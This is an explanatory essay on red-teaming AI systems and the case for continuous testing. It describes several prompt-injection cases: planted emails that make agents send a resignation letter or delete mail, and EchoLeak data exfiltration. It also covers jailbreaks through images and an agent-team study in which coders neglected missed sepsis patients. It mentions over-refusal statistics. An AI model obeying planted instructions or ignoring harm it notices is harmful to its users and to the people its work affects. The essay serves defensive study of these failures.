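# Unknown unknowns in adversarial testing of AI: fixed safeguards, break-fix cycles and the evidence for continuous testing

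## Red teaming, safeguards and unknown unknowns

Red teaming, also called adversarial testing, means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The colour comes from the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there through American simulations of the Cold War to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified computer systems. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now attack their own models and products in the same way, and use the results to improve their safeguards. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful behaviour, such as training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests, a filter on what the model reads or writes, or a limit on what it may do.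 Testers mostly look for failures they can imagine, but AI systems also fail in ways nobody imagined.

### A planted email

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent, a program that reads pages, clicks and types for its user, including in the user's email. OpenAI released it in October 2025 and reported thousands of hours of simulated attacks (University of Sydney, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how an attacker could still manipulate the agent. In the company's demonstration, an attacker emails the user instructions meant for the agent. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it finds the email in the inbox, follows the instructions, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

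The attacker was another language model, and no real employee resigned. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attempts that worked, to train the model to find such attacks. The model could try a draft on a simulation of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before finalizing it. OpenAI reports that the model also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports, but does not say whether the resignation email was one of them.

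In an indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. The user may never see those instructions. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user words a request so that the model does what its safeguards forbid. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness behind injections to the trouble language models have telling instructions from data. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reported that attackers had not yet adopted the technique in any significant way. That has begun to change. In October 2026, Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's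 AI assistant.

Testers usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim. When Anthropic began a trial of its browser agent in August 2025, it ran 123 test cases across 29 scenarios. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* gives a rate of 23.6% before the company added safeguards and 11.2% after. In one successful attack, an email disguised as a security notice got the agent to delete the user's mail.

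A single success rate can hide differences between routes of attack. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents, compared several routes into the same systems. Attacks by email succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model, while attacks through a group chat worked against every model tested. A developer who had tested only email would have seen a reassuring result and missed the weakness in group chat.

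Developers can also easily lower the rate by blocking too much. An assistant that distrusted every email would never resign on a user's behalf, but it would also be useless for answering mail. Testers therefore have to count false refusals, which are refusals of legitimate requests (developers often say "over-refusal"), separately. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, on test cases related to computer security, its coding agent refused malicious requests much more reliably with Claude Sonnet 5 than with the earlier Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

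### Known risks, known gaps and unknown unknowns

Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous when he distinguished the things people know they don't know from the things they don't know they don't know. For a team testing an email assistant, a known risk is a failure that someone has already named, so the team can test for it and guard against it. Indirect prompt injection was a known risk when OpenAI launched Atlas, since the company warned at the time that agents were susceptible to it.

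A known gap is an area that the team knows it has not tested. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing of language models is still limited to English. A team that has tested only English messages knows that it has no results for Portuguese, and can plan to get some. An unknown unknown is a failure that nobody on the team has thought of, so the team has neither designed a test for it nor noted that one is missing.

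Whether a failure counts as unforeseen depends on how finely one describes it. Described only as an agent obeying planted text, the resignation email exposed nothing unforeseen, because agents were already known to do this sometimes. But a filter has to recognise particular messages, and knowing the general category may not be enough. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which a single crafted email could extract data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had built a classifier against this category of attack, but the email evaded it. The harm from an unforeseen attack therefore depends largely on how far a safeguard generalises beyond the attacks its designers had in mind.

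### Errors made with high confidence

Machine-learning researchers had already given the phrase a narrower, measurable meaning. A predictive model typically attaches a confidence score to each answer. A wrong answer with high confidence is an unknown unknown, whereas one with low confidence is a known unknown because the low score indicates that the answer may be wrong.

In their 2011 workshop paper *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost describe a firm that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. Suppose a classifier correctly sorts 95% of the pages with hate speech and 95% of those without. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech and the classifier misses one of them, so an inspector must read some 20,000 pages to find that one. The usual shortcut is to inspect the cases on which the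 model is least certain. This finds more errors, but it steers the inspector away from those the model makes with confidence.

The researchers' remedy was to pay workers recruited online to look for pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers saw the classifier's output immediately. At first, the researchers paid a flat bonus for any error, and workers submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, because those were easier to find. The researchers then split the task by type of error and increased the bonus with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% in a conventional sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. For adult content, the rates were over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident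 that the page was harmless.

The comparison somewhat overstates the workers' success, because they could see the classifier's answer before submitting and drop the pages it got right. The 27% therefore leaves out their unsuccessful searches. The researchers also trained a new model on the errors that the workers had found, and it learned to sort them well, which suggests that the errors followed patterns. But it did badly on the errors from the conventional sample, and a model trained on that sample did badly on the workers' errors, so the two methods were finding different faults.

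Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, gave the hunting to an algorithm and left people only the job of supplying correct labels. Their example is a model that has seen black dogs and white and brown cats in training. Colour alone separates the two classes, so the model may learn colour, and then call a white dog a cat with high confidence. The method takes all the cases that a model has confidently placed in some class $c$ and groups those with similar features and similar confidence scores. It then asks a person for the true label of one case at a time. Each question earns

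$$u = \mathbb{1}[\text{true label} \neq c] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost},$$

that is, one point if the model was wrong, less a charge for the labelling, with $\gamma$ setting how heavily the charge counts. The algorithm samples every group once. From then on it picks the group with the highest sum of two terms: the average earnings so far, and a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for groups that it has seldom tried.

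On the cat and dog images, with a budget of questions equal to a fifth of the cases, the method beat the alternatives, including strategies that picked the cases least like the training data or those with the lowest confidence. However, the researchers had created most of the blind spots by removing whole subgroups from the training data. They write that the method works only if errors cluster and the recorded features distinguish the clusters, and that without such features no algorithm would do better than blind search.

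Both studies asked a question with a definite answer, such as whether a page contains hate speech, so the model's confidence score could be compared with the correct answer. The email agent handles an open-ended range of messages and tasks, and when it follows a planted instruction, no score marks this as a confident mistake. For such systems, the useful sense of "unknown unknown" is the wider one, a failure that testers have not thought of. This is harder to measure because it depends on gaps in the testers' knowledge as well as the model's.

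### Benchmarks, red-team exercises, audits and break-fix cycles

People use several terms for testing interchangeably, though they mean different things. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a fixed scoring method that anyone can run on any number of systems. Security benchmarks are often static attack sets, which are lists of known attacks. In a red-team exercise, people or programs look for failures in a particular system, often as adaptive attackers who change their approach in response to the defence. A one-off audit examines one version of a system once, with a fixed scope and end date, and may use either method. In a break-fix cycle, testers find failures, developers fix them, and testers attack the fixed system, repeating the process as many times as needed. Continuous testing repeats this cycle throughout development and after release.

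Microsoft's account shows most clearly why red teaming and benchmarking differ. The company set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, and that a new ability can bring a harm that has no test yet. The team worried that the persuasive power of newer models could bring such a harm, so it connected a language model to speech software and built a working prototype of an automated telephone scammer. Testing the model with a list of forbidden questions would not have shown that someone could build this.

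The same model may help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another, so one safety score cannot cover both uses. Some faults also lie outside the model. In a video-processing service, the team found an outdated component that would have let an attacker reach internal systems, a conventional software flaw that no test of the model would detect. In another operation, several injected prompts combined with an application's ability to run code caused private user data to leave the system. Weaknesses that arise from the interaction of parts, and do not appear when each part is tested alone, are called emergent vulnerabilities.

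The evidence is a team's description of its own work, with five selected case studies and no count of how many of the failures existing benchmarks would have caught. Bullwinkel and colleagues also see value in benchmarks, which make models easy to compare and take far less human effort than red teaming. What a red team discovers can also become the next benchmark.

A fixed benchmark becomes outdated as attacks improve. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against its browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in August 2026, says the company retired that test because none of its attacks still worked against the newest models. On a replacement test with stronger attacks, the success rate against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 was 16.7%. The two figures are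 not directly comparable, because the model's reasoning setting and the grading method also changed. Still, the model had hardly become weaker, while the attacks had become stronger. With the newest safeguards, the rates for the latest models on the new test were between zero and 0.3%, but these results apply only to attacks no stronger than those tested.

### The case for continuous testing

The argument for continuous testing joins three claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

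One claim is that static safeguards, which are designed against the failures known at the time and not revised afterwards, miss failures that nobody foresaw. EchoLeak is an example. The claim is stronger for filters, which have to recognise an attack, than for restrictions, which don't. In Atlas's logged-out mode, for instance, the agent has no access to the user's accounts, so a planted message cannot make it send a resignation from the user's email. The same restriction also prevents legitimate email tasks, such as writing an out-of-office reply.

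Another claim is that break-fix cycles reduce such failures, which has to mean more than blocking the attacks that testers have just found. Tech Digest reported that after OpenAI's repair the agent detected and blocked the resignation email, but a spokesperson declined to say whether successful attacks had measurably fallen. To check the claim properly, testers need held-out attacks, which they keep out of the repair process and try only on the repaired system. They also need to count false refusals and look for new faults, because repairs can introduce new risks, as Bullwinkel and colleagues warn in discussing the cycle Microsoft used for its Phi-3 models.

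The last claim is that continuous testing finds unknown unknowns better than a one-off audit. Majumdar and colleagues treat it as common knowledge that testing before release cannot anticipate every problem. They are probably right, but that shows only that an audit is incomplete. Continuous programmes also tend to have more testers, hours and money, which would lead them to find more failures regardless of timing. Showing that the timing helps would require comparing continuous testing, at equal effort, with both a single audit and an audit repeated after a year.

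## Why a fixed safeguard can miss faults that nobody foresaw

The argument that a fixed safeguard will miss something rests on four premises: people can enter almost anything into an AI system, its parts interact, users and attackers change their behaviour, and developers keep changing the system. Each premise explains a different kind of unforeseen failure, and some support continuous testing better than others.

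### Four sources of unforeseen failure

A language model accepts any text, and many models also accept images and sound, so designers cannot check every possible input. A familiar harm can therefore result from an input they did not anticipate. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that takes both text and pictures. It usually refused to produce illegal content when they typed the request, but often complied when the request was part of an image. Still, a safeguard can also work on inputs its designers did not have in mind. When the same team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, the models' refusals held up surprisingly well, although Microsoft had done the safety training only in English.

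Emergent vulnerabilities come from interactions between parts, so a system can fail even when each part works as intended. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that engineers can also build a secure system from insecure components, given the right controls. Testing the parts separately is therefore a poor guide to whether the whole system is secure.

A safeguard can stop working even if nobody changes it, because people adapt. Attackers study a filter and look for ways around it. Users change too, usually without bad intent. A user who checks every draft from an assistant in the first week may be sending them unread by the tenth, and a safeguard that relied on the user's attention then no longer works.

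An update can create a fault that did not exist during testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can read some text encodings that smaller ones cannot. A malicious instruction in such an encoding has no effect on the smaller model, but may work on the larger one that replaces it.

The cause of a fault affects the choice between a single test and continuous testing. Open-ended inputs and interacting parts cause faults that are present at release, so a developer could look for them beforehand with a larger and more varied test. Updates and new user habits create failures that no earlier test could have found, however large. A new attack on an unchanged system falls in between, because the weakness existed at release but a tester would have had to invent the attack to find it.

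### Complex adaptive systems

Researchers often sum up these premises by calling AI a complex adaptive system. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use the social scientist Herbert Simon's definition of a complex system. Its many parts "interact in a non-simple way", so even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer how the whole will behave. Holland (2006), in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, reserves the word "adaptive" for systems whose components adapt or learn as they interact. The parts of a mechanical watch do not learn, and a watchmaker can work out what they will do together. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) treats this as a difference in kind between complicated and complex adaptive systems. In a complex adaptive system, a small disturbance can set off a cascade, while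 a large intervention may have almost no effect.

A frozen model is complex in Simon's sense, because its billions of internal weights interact in ways that nobody can easily trace. But the model alone does not adapt by Holland's definition, since its weights stay the same until the developer changes them. The model responds to what a user wrote earlier in a conversation, but the conversation does not change the weights.

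A released product does fit this description if one counts the people around it. Users learn what the product can do, attackers learn what it blocks, and developers respond to both. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. The predictions influence what people pay, and those prices then feed into later predictions. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues that a regulation becomes part of the environment in which people choose their strategies, and so produces effects that its makers did not intend. The same reasoning applies to a filter once attackers can probe it.

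Kolt and colleagues conclude that governance should be a process of feedback and revision. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, which largely leaves out unpredictable ones. They argue mainly by analogy with finance, public health and climate policy, which gives a reason to expect fixed rules to fail but no estimate of how often they do.

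### Accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. According to Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed at the plant. Three of them had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made the situation worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

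Perrow classifies systems by how their parts interact and by how tightly they are coupled, meaning how little slack there is to stop a failure from spreading. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. Perrow argues that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he calls these accidents normal in that sense, even if they are rare. An AI agent that reads a mailbox and sends messages immediately has both properties. Requiring the user to approve each message adds some slack.

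The physician Richard Cook writes in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a paper on patient safety, that complex systems always contain several hidden flaws, each too small to cause a disaster alone. The set of flaws keeps changing as technology and working practices change, and as people try to remove them. A list of known flaws therefore becomes outdated even in a well-run hospital.

This work partly supports continuous testing, but it also gives reasons for caution. Cook argues that repairs made after an accident usually add complexity and so create new hidden flaws. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow (1999), *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown. Perrow recommended that the most dangerous systems be abandoned, shrunk or redesigned with simpler interactions and more slack. A break-fix cycle is closer to the rival high reliability theory,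 which relies on training and learning from experience. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system, and judged that Perrow's fitted better. However, Cook also argues that people need experience of failure to keep a system safe, which favours regular testing.

Perrow writes that failures of single components vastly outnumber true system accidents, and he attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill to large, avoidable mistakes. If AI is similar, many of its failures will resemble the outdated video component that Microsoft's team found, and routine checks will catch them. But system accidents are rare because several things have to go wrong together by chance. An attacker can try combinations until one works, so rarity offers much less protection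 against deliberate attacks.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

"Emergent" has another meaning in AI research, where it describes abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Kolt and colleagues accept this view. A model's prediction error during training falls smoothly as its size, data and computing power increase, but it is hard to predict which abilities it will gain. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which smaller models of similar design could not do. Kolt and colleagues compare such changes to water freezing at a certain temperature.

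Sceptics reply that the suddenness may come from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a test gives credit only when all ten are right. If a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, it scores about 0.1%. At 80% per step it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The test score seems to leap even though accuracy on each step has improved steadily. On this view, a test that gave credit for each step would have revealed the gradual improvement, and the model has not gained a new kind of ability.

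A safeguard can miss an ability that its designers did not expect, whether or not abilities appear abruptly. Sinha and colleagues mention this debate and observe that AI models routinely succeed and fail in ways that people do not predict. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to remain too hard for AI for several years. OpenAI's o3 then solved over 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models. The dispute matters more for what developers should do next. If the sceptics are right, finer measurements could turn some unknown unknowns into known risks before release. If abilities do appear abruptly, developers will have to rely more on testing each new model as it arrives.

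### An emergent vulnerability in a team of agents

Interactions between parts are easier to study than sudden abilities, because researchers can test the parts separately and together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this with AI agents that had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers ran the finished program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases.

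In the scenario, treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, and even a program that treated only those 27 would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to trade safety against money, and the share of cases they caught showed which they had favored.

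The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. The team's manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of the eight coders. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

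On another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Tests of a single agent, or of the team on the other task, would not have predicted how the team would behave on this one.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. The coders kept to their own modules, which is usually what a developer wants, and the teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did. Agents in teams were also less likely than single agents to try to fix the program when they noticed it was missing sick patients. A filter on each agent's messages would have found nothing to block, because no one had asked for anything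 forbidden.

To check the explanation, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught an estimated 24.1 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, 3.9 points remained, so the behaviours accounted for

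$$\frac{24.1-3.9}{24.1} \approx 84\%$$

of the difference. They repeated the calculation for several remedies:

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points of cases caught | Share of the gain that the three behaviours account for |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
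| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document barely affected how often agents tested the program, and the researchers infer that it made the agents' individual decisions more cautious. Together, the lead and the document brought teams back to roughly the single agent's level on both tasks, except that Opus 4.6 remained 8 points short on the news task.

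Mutual review, a more obvious remedy, did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not work either. In further tests with consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead helped teams running on Opus 4.1, though some other models had shown little gap to begin with.

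The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the 84% suggests. The researchers did not assign the three behaviours at random, and the model that read the transcripts was given each run's result, although it had to quote evidence for its judgements. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The results show that a developer could test a model alone, find it cautious, and still release an unsafe team of agents. They do not show how common such gaps are, since all the agents were Claude models and the researchers chose the two programming tasks because earlier work had found a gap there.

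### Wolf's theorem on long prompts

Even a single model may keep a behaviour that its safety training was meant to suppress. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result about this. They treat the model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

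Here $\mathbb{P}$ is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the badly behaved writer $\mathbb{P}_-$ before any prompt. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the badly behaved writer's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.

A prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. Text that the bad writer would be likelier to produce than the good one shifts weight towards the bad writer. The number $\beta$ is a lower limit on the average shift per sentence when the text comes from the bad writer. The theorem states that there is a prompt of

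$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the model's expected score falls below $\gamma+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ can be any positive number.

Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour rarer helps little. Suppose $\alpha$ is two in a billion, $\beta$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. The formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add less than one sentence.

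In an experiment with the chat version of Llama 2, the model's agreeableness broke down after roughly the number of sentences the theory predicted. The theory supposes that a model contains a badly behaved component, but nobody can extract one from a real model, so the researchers instead used a copy they had tuned to show the unwanted trait. The result fits the theory but doesn't establish that real models are built this way.

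Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that a long enough prompt can elicit any output with a non-zero probability, but this omits important conditions. Any model can be split mathematically into a mixture, but the theorem also requires the two writers to remain distinguishable as the text grows longer, and the bad one to stay bad whatever the prompt. It assumes that the model's weights are frozen, that every sentence has a correct score and that the attacker has room for the whole prompt. It does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely, so that $\alpha$ is zero. It also covers only the next sentence, so it does not show whether the model would give long and accurate harmful instructions. Finally, it proves that a prompt exists but does not show how hard it would be for an outsider to find.

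The theorem gives no special support to continuous testing, because it still applies after any number of repairs if each one makes a behaviour rarer without removing it. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ to be five times smaller for a model that was not trained on human feedback, and they conjecture from this that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to reach.

Defences outside the model may escape the theorem, though some face limits of their own. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves an impossibility result for defences wrapped around a model that respond smoothly to small changes in the input and preserve the model's usefulness. The result does not cover filters with sharp cut-offs, changes to the system's architecture or human approval.

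### Structural defences

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that a designer who changes an agent's architecture to limit what it can do may not need to foresee how someone will attack it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers may fool the model. They propose designing agents so that untrusted material, once read, cannot trigger a harmful action.

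"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six ways to limit what untrusted text can make an agent do. In the simplest, the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results, so text in those results cannot influence it. In another, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. In OpenAI's demonstration, a planted email made an agent write to the chief executive when it was supposed to set an out-of-office reply. The email could not have done this if the agent had committed to setting the reply before it opened the inbox. A third arrangement gives each untrusted document to a separate model without tools, which may return only something simple, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious file can still cause that model to misclassify it as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent email other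 files to an attacker.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, presents CaMeL, a system that combines several of these ideas. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model turns the user's request into a plan, and another, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data. A separate program tracks the source of each piece of data and checks it against security rules before every action. If hidden text changes the recipient of a message, the rules can stop private data from reaching the new recipient. CaMeL blocked nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, while completing tasks about as well as before.

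Such a defence can stay fixed while attackers adapt, which refutes the strong version of the argument, that every static safeguard must eventually fail against new attacks. But a structural defence protects only the properties that somebody has specified. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to a boss. If the assistant has fixed its plan in advance, hidden text in the calendar cannot add another action or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email. If the user had asked for a reply to the chief executive, hidden text could have turned that reply into a resignation.

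More detailed rules help only where someone has thought to write them. An ordinary sandbox restricts what a program can reach, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if it allows email at all, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check where the data came from, but somebody has to decide which data may go to whom, and revisit that decision whenever the agent gains a new tool. The program that enforces the rules can also have weaknesses. CaMeL's is based on the programming language Python, which has features that make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of information. In the sepsis experiment, the agents could build a dangerous program using only permitted tools.

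Structural defences also make agents less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately prevent their agents from performing arbitrary tasks, and doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. Asking the user to approve sensitive actions restricts agents less, but tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions.

Even so, specifying harms is often much easier than predicting attacks. A rule that private files must not leave the company covers methods that nobody has invented yet, so testers can concentrate on whether the system enforces it. Continuous testing is more useful when the harm comes from the content of a permitted email or a decision about which patients to treat, because nobody can list in advance everything that would make the email or decision wrong.

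## What a finite test says about the faults it did not find

When developers cannot write a rule against every harm, they have to test the system many times. Any such test only samples what the system will do. Testers can use statistics on that sample to put an upper limit on how often the system fails. With stronger assumptions, they can also estimate how many kinds of failure they have not yet seen.

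### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of its uses, and testers make $n$ independent trials. They will see no failure at all with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

When $n$ trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives $3/n$ as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials cannot show that.

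Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used static attack set, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur also calculated how often an unsafe model would pass by luck:

| True failure rate | Clean result in 520 trials | In 2,100 trials | In 10,000 trials | In 100,000 trials |
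|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless. A clean result is good evidence about common failures, though poor evidence about rare ones. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. After 520 trials without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, that probability falls only to 44%.

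The calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, but benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template. If a model resists one of them, it will probably resist the others too. Kaur uses a standard correction,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

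Testers also have to say what they are counting. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt but, as Kaur points out, did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is the one that would matter to them.

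### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 63% after 100 tries and 99% after about 460. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw success rates rise when it repeated attacks on an agent.

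The formula fails if some attacks always work and others never do. Suppose one of 100 prompts always works and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who tries all 100 is certain to succeed, while one who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of succeeding. The average would also be 1% if every prompt worked 1% of the time, so testers need to report how many different attacks they tried and how often they repeated each.

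### Estimating the kinds of fault nobody has seen

Testers can use the failures they have found to estimate what they have missed. Suppose they run 10,000 trials, sort the failures into kinds, and find that $f_1 = 40$ kinds occurred exactly once and $f_2 = 20$ kinds occurred exactly twice.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure is

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{40}{10{,}000} = 0.4\%.$$

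We can see why by treating one of the 10,000 trials, chosen at random, as the next trial. It shows something the others did not only if it is the sole example of its kind, which is true of 40 trials. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, as Böhme recounts in *STADS* (2018).

The estimate can be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a theorem that bounds its error for independent samples from any distribution. For 10,000 trials at 95% confidence, the bound is about five percentage points, over ten times the estimate itself. The actual error can be much smaller. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that the method performs almost as well as one that had some advance information about the true probabilities.

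A second formula, called Chao1, estimates how many kinds remain unseen. Call this number $f_0$, and suppose that each rare kind turns up $\lambda$ times on average in a test of this size. Then $f_1$ should be about $\lambda f_0$, and $f_2$ about $\lambda^2 f_0/2$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives

$$f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{40^2}{2\times 20} = 40.$$

If some rare kinds of failure are rarer than others, the number of unseen kinds will tend to be higher than the formula's estimate, so the estimate is a lower bound. The testers should expect at least 40 unseen kinds of failure, with a combined probability of about 0.4% per trial. If real use resembled the test, 10 million uses would produce about 40,000 failures of those kinds.

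However, most of the 40 would not appear soon, and the testers should expect less than one new kind in the next 100 trials. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) compared several estimators on 15 answers that a language model gave to the same question. Chao1 estimated too high a number because it estimates how many kinds exist in total, while the researchers wanted to know how many would turn up in a fixed number of further samples.

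Both formulas give zero when testers have seen no failures, but a short test is too little evidence for that conclusion. The rule of three is safer in that case.

### Species estimates in software testing

Ecologists use these formulas to estimate how many insect species live in a forest from the insects they have caught. Böhme applied them to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. Each input counts as a captured animal, and each distinct path through the tested program's code as a species.

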